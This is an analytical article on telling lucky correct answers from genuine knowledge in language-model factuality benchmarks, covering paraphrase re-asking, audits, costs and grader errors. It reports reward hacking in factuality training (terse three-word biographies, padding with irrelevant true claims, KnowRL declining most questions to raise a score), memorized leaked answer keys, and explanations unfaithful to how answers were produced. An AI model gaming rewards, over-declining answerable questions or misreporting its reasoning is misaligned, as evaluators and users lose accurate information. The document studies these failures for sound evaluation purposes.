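There may be no single correct description, but an evaluator can still rule out unhelpful ones. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs a description that applies before anyone has checked the answer, such as "birthdays of lesser-known artists" rather than "questions the model gets right." "Facts retrieved by a particular internal mechanism" would help only if someone could detect that mechanism when the model answers. A developer who can inspect the network may therefore have good reason to use a different description from a user's.

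### Leaked answers

A model that has memorized a leaked answer key resembles Temp. It gives the right answer every time an evaluator repeats the question, but its score doesn't come from the ability the evaluator wanted to measure. The leak makes the model look as though it knows a lot about art, just as the helper makes Temp's thermometer look accurate.

But the comparison fails in one important respect, because Temp's helper changes the room to match the thermometer, while nobody changes Racim's birthday to match the model. The model's answer comes from the fact, through an answer key whose makers took some care to get it right. A student who learned the date from the same answer key would know when Racim was born, just as Morris knows where the tower is, even though the student was supposed to learn it from an encyclopedia.

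Whether a leaked answer shows the relevant competence therefore depends on what the benchmark is for. In a test of factual recall, memory is the relevant ability, and a model that has memorized June 24 may really know Racim's birthday. But a mathematics test is meant to measure problem solving, and a model that remembers that the answer to a problem is 156 hasn't shown that it can solve the problem, even if it knows the answer.

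What the model memorized also matters. If it learned that the answer to question 17 is "C", it may know nothing about the subject and will probably get the question wrong if someone reorders the options. If it learned "June 24" only as the reply to one exact question, it may be unable to say how old Racim was at the end of 1920. That answer would be reliable but, like Alvin's belief, unconnected to everything else, so it would fail Pritchard's requirement that an ability fit in with the others. If the model's other answers fit the date, it has learned the fact properly, wherever it found it.

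Evaluators can also use mistakes in the answer key to distinguish knowledge from memorization of the key. Wei and colleagues estimate that SimpleQA has about 130 faulty items. When the reference answer is false, a model that knows the fact is marked wrong, while one that memorized the key is marked correct. An unusually high number of answers that match these false references would suggest that the model had learned from the key. Evaluators would have to exclude ambiguous questions, as well as mistakes that are common on the web, which a model could have learned there.

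Even if every leaked answer counted as knowledge, the score would be misleading. A developer who sees 90% on 1,000 art questions expects about 90% on the next 1,000. If the first 1,000 leaked and the next didn't, the model could know every correct answer it gave on the first set and still do much worse on the second. Lucky guesses make it doubtful that a model knows the facts in its correct answers, whereas leaks mainly make those facts unrepresentative of what else it might need to know.

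### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

Virtue reliabilism would be easier to apply if researchers could look inside a model and see how it produced an answer. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova and colleagues consider a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may give this same answer because it learned where Lindgren was born or because it assumes that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden.

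Saynova and colleagues built sets of examples for exact recall, for shortcuts like this one, for guesswork and for ordinary text prediction. They used two methods to find which parts of the network mattered for the model's output, and got a distinct pattern for each set. Processing in the middle layers was important for exact recall, while late processing at the last word before the answer was critical for shortcuts and guesses.

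This is encouraging because it suggests that a model's internal patterns can differ depending on whether it recalls a correct answer from memory or reaches the same answer by a shortcut. But a difference between groups of examples doesn't mean researchers can reliably classify a single answer. They also have to decide which examples count as recall, and the internal patterns can be no more trustworthy than that decision.

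A simpler test is to remove the part of the question that a knowledgeable model would need. If a model still names the capital when a painter's name is removed from a question about where the painter was born, it can get the answer without knowing anything about that painter. Sadi and colleagues' stripped questions worked similarly. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Biran and colleagues filtered out facts that a model could predict without a critical part of the question, to study the remaining answers as something closer to knowledge.

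But the filter may remove too much. Suppose a model has learned that a certain painter was born in the capital, and also answers with the capital whenever it doesn't know. It uses its knowledge when given the painter's name and falls back on the default only when the name is missing, but the filter discards the fact anyway because the answer is the same. Similarly, a skilled archer's shot can be apt even if the target is so large that a beginner would have hit it. To find out whether the model used its knowledge or its default when given the name, researchers would have to interfere with one of them and see whether the answer changed.

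Relying on a shortcut can also be a form of competence. A model that names the capital as every painter's birthplace may have learned this pattern from good evidence. It has a real competence at saying where painters from that country usually come from, and its answer to that question is apt. But when asked where one particular painter was born, it has only good odds, like the lottery ticket holder. Pritchard admits that it is hard to explain in terms of ability alone why the ticket holder doesn't know, which is one reason to keep safety as a separate condition.

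### Right answers with wrong reasons

A bad method can give a correct answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, and the correct answer is 1/3. An evaluation that scores only correctness gives the first answer full credit.

Fan and colleagues note that training often rewards a correct final answer even when the reasoning is flawed, so a model that crossed out the sixes could become more likely to do it again. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can make it easy to reward correct intermediate steps as well. There is no equally simple way to check each sentence of an answer to a factual question.

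Fan and colleagues therefore tried rewarding the model for sentences whose subject and object often appeared near each other in Wikipedia, and separately for a correct final answer. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's average accuracy on five factual benchmarks from 30.3% to 37.7%. But the share of supported claims in its reasoning, measured on different questions, rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can give many more correct answers without its reasoning becoming much more accurate.

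This reward is also a weak sign of competence, because it doesn't depend on how the subject and object are related. Saying that a painter was born in the capital gets the same reward as saying that she died there. If she moved to the capital as an adult and became famous, the two names will appear together often, and the reward will favor the false claim about her birthplace.

It would help if models could correctly explain how they got their answers. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.5's explanations were correct in two technical tasks. In the first, the model tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. In each round it received processor measurements, suggested what was slowing the program down, and chose one of 12 changes. Its changes improved performance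 72% of the time, but the measurements supported its explanations only 41% of the time.

If both figures cover the same rounds, the model succeeded without a supported explanation in at least 31% of them, or at least 43% of its successes. For one program, for example, it recommended a change meant to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

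In the second task, the model adjusted the training of a small neural network that classified images. It could see more direct measurements of what was going wrong, and these supported 90% of its explanations, but only 60% of its changes helped. Once, it correctly identified why training had become unstable, but the error was even larger after its fix.

These figures are rough. Chacón Sartori estimates that the share of supported explanations could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points, partly because an explanation can be right about something the measurements don't capture. The experiment used only three kinds of processor measurement. A further experiment gave the model different amounts of information about earlier rounds. Average success rates in the compiler task were 33.3% and 20%, far below 72%, and Chacón Sartori doesn't explain the difference.

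Chacón Sartori compares the successes in the compiler task to Gettier cases and calls them lucky, but a case from Brian Skyrms, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests they may not be. Pete strikes a match and expects it to light because that brand always has. The match is defective and lights only because a burst of radiation happens to ignite it. Pete's usual method failed, and his prediction came true by coincidence. The model's changes, by contrast, may have worked in the usual way, since programmers have long found that such changes speed up such programs, even if the model's explanation was wrong.

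Virtue reliabilists accept that people can have competences they can't explain. Their standard example is someone who reliably tells male chicks from female ones but can't say how. If the model's choices come from a reliable rule of thumb, its success can be apt even though its explanation is mistaken. To decide whether the success was lucky, we would need to know how often such choices work in similar programs, not just whether the explanation was correct.

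The experiment also compares the explanations with the computer's behavior, not with what happened inside the model. An explanation can match one without matching the other. A doctor in the past might have prescribed willow bark and sincerely explained that it would balance the patient's humors. The bark helped for another reason, but the doctor's stated reason was still the real cause of the prescription. Someone can also give a medically correct explanation for a choice they actually made out of habit.

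People often misreport the causes of their own choices, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. A model has a similar problem because it produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and training can make them more plausible without making them more faithful to the process that produced the answer. The written steps may still affect the answer, particularly in a long calculation where each step uses the previous result. One way to check is to change a step and see whether the final answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after someone replaces its reasoning with nonsense, the reasoning probably didn't produce that answer.

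More reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Chacón Sartori let models reason for longer, mismatches between explanation and success fell from 50% to 20%, but the standard setting still produced the largest speedup. An evaluator who rewarded only good explanations could therefore have chosen the less useful system.

### Five definitions applied to models

Fierro and colleagues made an early attempt to connect these debates to language models in 2024. They turned five definitions of knowledge from philosophy into conditions that a model might meet:

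- True belief: the model is confident of a true statement, accepts what follows from it, and accepts nothing that contradicts it.
- Justified true belief: the model is confident of a true statement, and there is some justification for it, such as a sound chain of reasoning or a source in the training data.
- Knowledge as basic: the statement is in the model's "knowledge bank", and we can't break knowledge down into belief and other parts.
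- Virtue: the model believes a true statement, and only truthfulness motivates the belief.
- Prediction: the model believes something true that also helps it make correct and relevant predictions.

Some of the philosophical labels are questionable. For example, Fierro and colleagues attribute the second definition to Robert Nozick, although his best-known theory replaced justification with sensitivity.

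They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The survey described an imaginary discovery that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a statement based on each definition. For the virtue definition, 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists chose 4 or 5. For justified true belief, 47% and 57% did. Computer scientists were more sympathetic to true belief alone, with 52% agreeing, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed.

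The result supports Sosa's view less than it seems to. The virtue definition came from Linda Zagzebski, who emphasizes a person's motives, whereas Sosa's archer needs skill but no particular motive. The difference matters for models because it is much easier to test whether a model has a reliable memory than whether it is motivated by truth. Fierro and colleagues quote Sosa's description of an intellectual virtue as a quality that helps "maximize one's surplus of truth over error", but they based their test on a different definition. The sample was also small, so the 62% represents only about 33 philosophers, and it consisted of volunteers recruited largely through mailing lists.

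The two groups disagreed more about whether models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said that the models of the time had no knowledge and 11% said that they did. The computer scientists were almost evenly split between no (31%) and yes (34%). Asked about models in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said that they could have knowledge.

Fierro and colleagues left open how to test for virtue. They suggested tracing an answer to a document in the training data and checking whether the model's internal activity distinguished reliable documents from unreliable ones. That would help distinguish a model that learned Racim's birthday in a museum catalog from one that learned the same date on an unreliable website. But a model that can recognize reliable documents might not have used that ability when it learned this date.

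Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. In a small demonstration, Llama 3 8B output that platypuses are mammals, that mammals don't lay eggs, and that platypuses do. Fierro and colleagues concluded that it didn't meet the strict true-belief definition of knowing that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers implied the opposite. It met the prediction definition, since mammals almost never lay eggs, and the justification definition, because it could give a sound step-by-step explanation. The strict verdict seems too harsh, because people say that birds fly even though they know that penguins don't.

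## Designing an evaluation that detects luck, and what it costs

No single test fully captures safety, sensitivity or competence, but an evaluator can combine a rough version of each. One practical design has four steps:

1. Ask every question once and grade the answers as correct, wrong or declined.
2. Take the questions the model got right and ask them again in four new wordings.
3. Change the facts where the item allows it. If the system answers from documents, alter a document. Otherwise, ask a near-identical question with a different correct answer.
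4. Draw a random sample of the correct answers and have people examine how the model produced them.

Each step detects some lucky answers that the earlier steps miss. A model that guesses a different birthday each time will probably fail the second step. A model that names the capital as every painter's birthplace passes the second step but fails the third, when the evaluator asks about a painter born elsewhere. A model that gets the age gap between George Frederic Watts and Ellen Terry right because two mistakes cancel out may pass all three steps, so the auditor has to find the mistakes.

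Strict accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every wording, so evaluators need to re-ask only the questions it got right the first time. Re-asking only those questions biases other measures, because it detects answers that change from right to wrong but misses those that change from wrong to right. On SimpleQA, the two kinds of change were about equally common for GPT-4.1.

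The new wordings can go beyond ordinary paraphrase. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote each question in two forms. For example, one form asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, and the other asks for the birth date of the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. Eight leading models did about equally well on both forms. A model that fails the second form may know the date but not recognize the description, so that failure is weaker evidence of luck than failing an ordinary paraphrase.

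In the fourth step, the auditor can remove the painter's name to see whether the answer stays the same, ask for the facts the answer depends on, and read the pages a search system opened. The auditor then judges the answer "lucky", "not lucky" or "can't tell". The evaluator should draw the sample for this step before seeing the results of steps two and three, so that the sample also shows how much luck those steps missed.

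### How FAITH decides what a model knows

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, already separate lucky answers from knowledge in a method for training models to be more factual. They sort a model's responses into six categories:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Known and correct | Known but wrong | Known but declined |
| Model doesn't know it | Unknown but correct | Unknown and wrong | Unknown and declined |

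"Unknown but correct" is roughly what this debate calls a lucky correct answer. It does not count toward the truthfulness score, which is the share of all questions that end up as "known and correct" or "unknown and declined". Suppose a model gets 450 of 1,000 questions right, 50 of them without knowing the answer, and declines 200 others that it doesn't know. It scores 45% on correctness alone and 60% on truthfulness.

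Dong and colleagues test what a model knows by asking each question six times, with a different sample question and answer in the prompt each time. They count the model as knowing the answer if it responds correctly at least once. They reason that a model that knows a fact should give it at least half the time, so it would miss six times in a row at most once in 64 cases.

Six failures are therefore good evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, but one success in six is poor evidence that it does. The table shows how often a model would pass stricter and looser versions of the rule, if its six answers were independent:

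| Right answers required | 25% chance on each try | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 82% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 0.5% | 11% | 89% |
| All 6 | 0.02% | 1.6% | 53% |

Under the actual rule, someone guessing among four options would be credited with knowing 82% of the answers. The rule works much better for birthdays, where a blind guesser would pass less than 2% of the time. For an evaluation, requiring four or five right answers out of six would be a better compromise, since it excludes most guesses and still accepts most answers a model gives reliably.

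Dong and colleagues also check whether all six answers mean the same thing, which gives them the data for a stricter rule. If the answers all match in meaning and one is right, all six are right. They separately label questions that a model gets wrong in the same way every time, which a pure consistency test would mistake for knowledge. But the six categories use only the looser test.

Even the loose label carries some information. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with most of the FAITH method. On all four datasets, it was right more than twice as often on questions labeled known as on those labeled unknown. However, it almost never declined a question, even though it was given the labels and 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, were labeled unknown.

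### How many answers the test needs

For a benchmark of 1,000 items on which a model gets 400 right, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Graded answers |
|---|---|
| Every question once | 1,000 |
| The same, plus four new wordings of the 400 correct items | 2,600 |
| The same, plus one near-identical question for each correct item | 3,000 |
| Every question in five wordings, four times each | 20,000 |

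The largest design is better at catching answers that are only slightly unstable. An answer with an 80% chance of being right each time has a 41% chance of being right on all of four more tries, but only about a 1% chance of being right on all of nineteen. Four tries are enough to catch cruder luck, since a one-in-four guess would be right on all four only 0.4% of the time. The largest design also separates randomness from the effect of wording, but an evaluator who wants to know only whether an answer is reliable doesn't need that.

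Extra runs don't make up for having too few questions. If a model gets 30% of 1,000 questions right in every wording, the estimate for similar questions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, however many times the evaluator repeats each one.

An evaluator who needs only strict accuracy can reduce re-asks further by dropping an item as soon as the model misses it. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on each new wording, this takes an average of about 2.2 re-asks per item instead of four. Dropping items early saves nothing if the model's answers never change.

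The size of the audit depends on how precise the estimate has to be. To estimate a share p to within m, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

answers. The worst case is p = 0.5, and with m = 0.05 this gives 385. If the evaluator only wants to know how many of these particular 400 correct answers were lucky, 197 are enough, because the sample then covers half of them. To estimate the difference between two models' lucky shares to within 5 points, the evaluator needs about 769 answers from each, which is more correct answers than many models give on a benchmark of this size.

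Statistical methods can reduce the number of runs further. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, which uses patterns across questions and prompts to estimate missing results. On MMLU, it accurately estimated how scores would vary across 100 prompt templates from about as many answers as two ordinary runs require. This shows how much a total score depends on the prompt, but it is less useful for detecting luck, because it estimates the distribution of total scores and can't confirm that the model would give Mohammed Racim's birthday correctly again.

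Another shortcut is to measure the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, without generating any text. Pan and colleagues found that one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, failed more often on questions where it assigned the reference answers a lower probability. Evaluators need access to the model's probabilities, and a model that always favors the capital will assign it a high probability even for painters it knows nothing about.

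### What it costs

Running the models is cheap for short questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The first row of the table gives the cost if a question takes 100 input tokens and the answer 500 output tokens, and the same model grades the answer using 1,500 input tokens and 10 output tokens. The second row assumes answers of 5,000 tokens, and the third assumes a search agent that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000.

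| Type of answer | 1,000 answers | 2,600 answers | 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | $33 | $86 | $664 |
| Long reasoning | $213 | $554 | $4,264 |
| With web search | $492 | $1,280 | $9,848 |

Evaluators may pay less if they can wait for the results. Anthropic's rate card for its earlier 5.1 models lists half price for questions sent in batches. Researchers who run models themselves need computing time instead. Romanou and colleagues estimate that running their open-weight models took about 300 hours on a single graphics processor. Their whole study, which also covered two commercial models, took more than 1,800 runs.

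If two people each spend ten minutes auditing each of 385 answers, the audit takes about 128 hours and costs $6,400 at $50 an hour, over 70 times the cost of the 2,600 short answers. Checking four paraphrases of each item at 30 seconds apiece takes another 33 hours, but evaluators can reuse the paraphrases for every model they test. They have to repeat the audit for each model, because each model produces its answers differently.

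A small company could easily afford the second step but might skip the audit. Its evaluation would then miss stable shortcuts and errors that cancel out, so the company should describe the result as a measure of stability rather than knowledge.

### Errors in the test itself

Errors in a test for luck can make known answers look lucky. If 4% of paraphrases change a question's meaning, about 18% of sets of five will contain at least one that does, since 1 − 0.96⁵ is about 0.18. With four paraphrases, the figure is about 15%, so in the worst case a model that knew all 400 of its correct answers would appear to have been lucky on about 60 of them.

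The error rate depends partly on what counts as a change in meaning. The human check by Faghih and colleagues required two questions to "ask the exact same thing", and agreement with the automatic checks was lowest for GSM8K, at 92.4%. Romanou and colleagues asked only whether the new version kept the same answer and the information needed to find it, and 99.8% of their cases passed. The looser standard is the right one here, because a paraphrase that changes the tone or emphasis of a question about Racim's birthday is harmless if the answer is still June 24.

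Stricter checks can reduce the number of usable paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, agreement with people on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%, and the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.4 to 7.3. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, the average fell to 4.4. It is cheaper to have a person read only the paraphrases on which at least one model's answer went from right to wrong. If a paraphrase is bad, the evaluator should remove it for every model, not just the one that failed.

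Graders make errors too, and each additional answer gives them another chance to make one. If a grader wrongly rejects a random 1% of correct answers, a model that is always right will appear to fail at least once on 5% of questions when each is asked five times, and on 18% when each is asked twenty times. Evaluators can avoid many of these false failures by grading each distinct answer to a question once and reusing the grade whenever the model repeats it, which also saves money.

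Some grading rules are wrong in a consistent way. Dong and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it, so "1896" counts as correct when the reference answer is "June 24, 1896". On questions with less clear-cut answers, the choice of grader can matter a great deal. When Amatya and colleagues regraded TruthfulQA answers with a different model, up to a third of the labels changed.

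Human auditors are also imperfect. Two of the researchers in the same study independently checked 300 claims from longer answers against the evidence, without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed on 78% of them. On the claims where they agreed, the automatic checker was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Whether an answer was lucky is harder to judge than whether evidence supports a claim, so auditors would probably disagree at least as often. A sample of 385 estimates, with a margin of 5 points, the share of all answers that the auditors would call lucky, which may differ from the true share. The evaluator should therefore also publish how often the auditors agreed.

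Reference answers can also be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for errors in the results themselves. Normally, stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to give the reference answer. If they are less likely to, the reference answer may be wrong. Land and Bikel describe the chance that a model of ability θ gives the reference answer as

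P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c and d are the chances for an extremely weak and an extremely strong model. They fit this curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the second curve fits better, the item is suspect.

They applied this to results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, some with multiple-choice questions and some where the task is to pick the better of several replies. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label. Counting how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer that differed from the label did nearly as well, at 91.5%, so evaluators with fewer models can still find many errors. However, GPT-5.4 determined which labels were wrong, based on the judgments of several other strong models. A misconception that strong models share could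 cause a correct label to be flagged and then confirmed as wrong, so a person should check a suspect item before anyone changes it.

The same method can reveal models that have learned a benchmark's mistakes. One model trained to score other models' replies agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel think that the benchmark data may have leaked into its training, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

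Some questions have more than one defensible reference answer. Pan and colleagues collected 1,094 questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. They started from pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard, and kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported each answer and human reviewers approved it. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers on 52.4% of the questions and only one on 45.3%.

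A model that has read both dates for Mother Teresa's birth may answer August 26 under one wording and August 27 under another. That looks like guessing, although the model has accurately learned what is in its sources. Under SimpleQA's rules, a model that reports both dates would do no better, because one of them contradicts the reference answer. Accepting either date would give some credit for a false one, since she was born on only one day. It is safer to leave such items out of a test for luck, or to count them separately and give full credit for reporting the disagreement.

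### Training to pass the test

Developers can make a model more consistent without teaching it any new facts. Suppose a model has narrowed each of 1,000 birthdays down to ten dates and picks one at random every time. It will get about 100 right on the first try and almost certainly none in all five wordings. If its developer trains it to always pick the earliest of the ten dates, it will still get about 100 right, but in every wording, so its strict accuracy will rise from zero to about 10%.

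Evaluators can detect this guessing from the wrong answers, because the model repeats its 900 errors as consistently as its correct answers. They should therefore also re-ask some of the questions the model got wrong and report how often a stable answer is correct, which is only 10% of the time for this model. Re-asking 100 of those questions in four wordings adds 400 answers to the test. A penalty for errors would also discourage such guessing.

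Factuality training has already shown how models come to satisfy a reward without becoming more factual. Amatya and colleagues retrained the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five methods meant to improve factuality, including FAITH. None was substantially better than the untrained model on a common set of tests. They trained each method only once and often with less computing power than its developers had used, so the methods might do better at full scale. But the results show what the rewards actually encouraged:

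- FactGRPO's reward gave credit for any claim that evidence supported, even if it was irrelevant. Of the biographies its model wrote, 36% contained such claims. A biography of Racim could earn more by adding true facts about the history of Algiers.
- FAITH's training made biographies shrink from an average of 274 words to 3. The share of supported claims was slightly higher than the untrained model's, but only because the model made so few claims.
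- KnowRL's reward was 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error, so answering made sense only with more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

The released KnowRL model declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but the reported score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because it excluded declined questions.

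Developers could use similar tricks to train models to pass a test for luck. They could train on the published wordings, so evaluators should write new ones for each round and keep them secret until it ends. If auditors gave credit for convincing explanations, developers would have a reason to train models to produce them, so auditors should rely mainly on how the answers change when the question is changed.

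### Systems that search the web

When a system searches the web, its answer depends on the search engine, the pages it finds and how the model reads them. Any of these can make a correct answer unreliable. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that the French Open was the major tennis tournament Pete Sampras didn't win in the 20th century. After receiving passages about his 1996 defeat at Wimbledon, it changed its answer to Wimbledon. Such reversals were rare, and on one dataset 87% of the answers that changed after retrieval went from wrong to right. But they show that testing the model without its search tool doesn't test the system people use.

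Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured how much answers change when a system has more documents to search, with the model, the prompt and the search settings held fixed. Since a model's answers vary somewhat anyway, Ning subtracts the disagreement between repeated runs on the same collection:

excess change = disagreement between collections − disagreement within a collection

When Ning compared the meaning of the answers to 400 questions, the excess was 10.3 points, although accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. On 40 of the questions, the system consistently gave one answer with the old collection and a different answer with the new one. Repeating these questions with either collection alone would have made the answers look perfectly stable.

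An evaluator can therefore test such a system on saved search results or on the live web. Using the same saved results for every run compares models more fairly, because they all read the same pages. Repeating the questions on the live web on different days better shows what users will experience. If the system answers a question correctly from the saved results but not on the live web, its correct answer depended on which pages the search returned. The model was lucky in the evidence it got if it would have recognized a bad page, but the problem is worse if it would have believed whichever page came first.

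A changed answer isn't always a bad sign, because the fact may have changed. The evaluator has to record when each run took place and recheck the reference answer, or limit the live test to facts that can't change, such as birthdays. The evaluator should also block pages that contain the benchmark's answers.

A saved copy also makes the third step of the protocol easy, because the evaluator can edit both reliable and obviously unreliable pages and see which edits show up in the answer.

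### One score or several

Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, because average, strict and best-case accuracy answer different questions. For a model tested on 1,000 items, a full report might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Correct on the first try | 400 |
| Wrong on the first try | 200 |
| Declined on the first try | 400 |
| Correct in all five wordings | 300 |
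| Correct at first, but wrong in at least one new wording | 70 |
| Correct at first, with no errors but at least one "I don't know" | 30 |

The report should also give the audited lucky share with its margin of error, how often a stable answer was right, the number and kind of wordings, and the results of the near-identical questions. Someone who can check every answer would look mainly at the first line. A hospital would care more about the 200 errors and the 70 answers that became wrong. The 30 that became "I don't know" are much less dangerous.

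The case for a single score is that people will use one anyway. If evaluators publish six numbers, a developer can advertise whichever is highest, and journalists will probably report the simplest. Developers also need a clear target, and several unranked measures may not change what they train for. An evaluator could, for example, give one point for each item the model answers correctly in all five wordings and subtract one for each wrong first answer. The model in the table would score 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, compared with 40% under correctness-only scoring.

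But any such formula depends on how much worse an error is than an unstable answer, and that differs between users. The people who run a public benchmark should probably choose one ranking formula in advance and publish the full results alongside the ranking. If they also release the grade for every answer, others can apply their own weights, and researchers can use methods like Land and Bikel's to look for mistakes in the reference answers.

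### Where the extra cost is worth paying

The tests are more useful when the questions are easy to guess. Blind guessing would produce about 300 correct answers on 600 yes/no questions, but only about two on 600 questions asking for birthdays in a known year. Collecting 1,600 extra answers to find two lucky ones makes little sense, although the tests may also find partial knowledge and answers that depend on the question's wording.

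The extra cost is easiest to justify when a system will answer the same kinds of questions many times, errors have serious consequences, and nobody checks the answers. A hospital that uses a model for drug doses should at least repeat and reword the questions, and auditing a few hundred answers costs little compared with a serious mistake. The extra testing is also justified for a search system that acts on what it reads, because a new page can change its answers without changing its accuracy much. Widely used public benchmarks can spread the cost of writing good paraphrases over every model they test.

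Tests for luck add least when a developer only wants to know whether this year's model beats last year's and the two are 20 points apart. They also add little when users can easily check each answer, as a programmer can by running code against a good test suite. If errors in the paraphrases, grades and audits could explain the difference between two models' shares of lucky answers, running the same questions more times won't show which model is more reliable.
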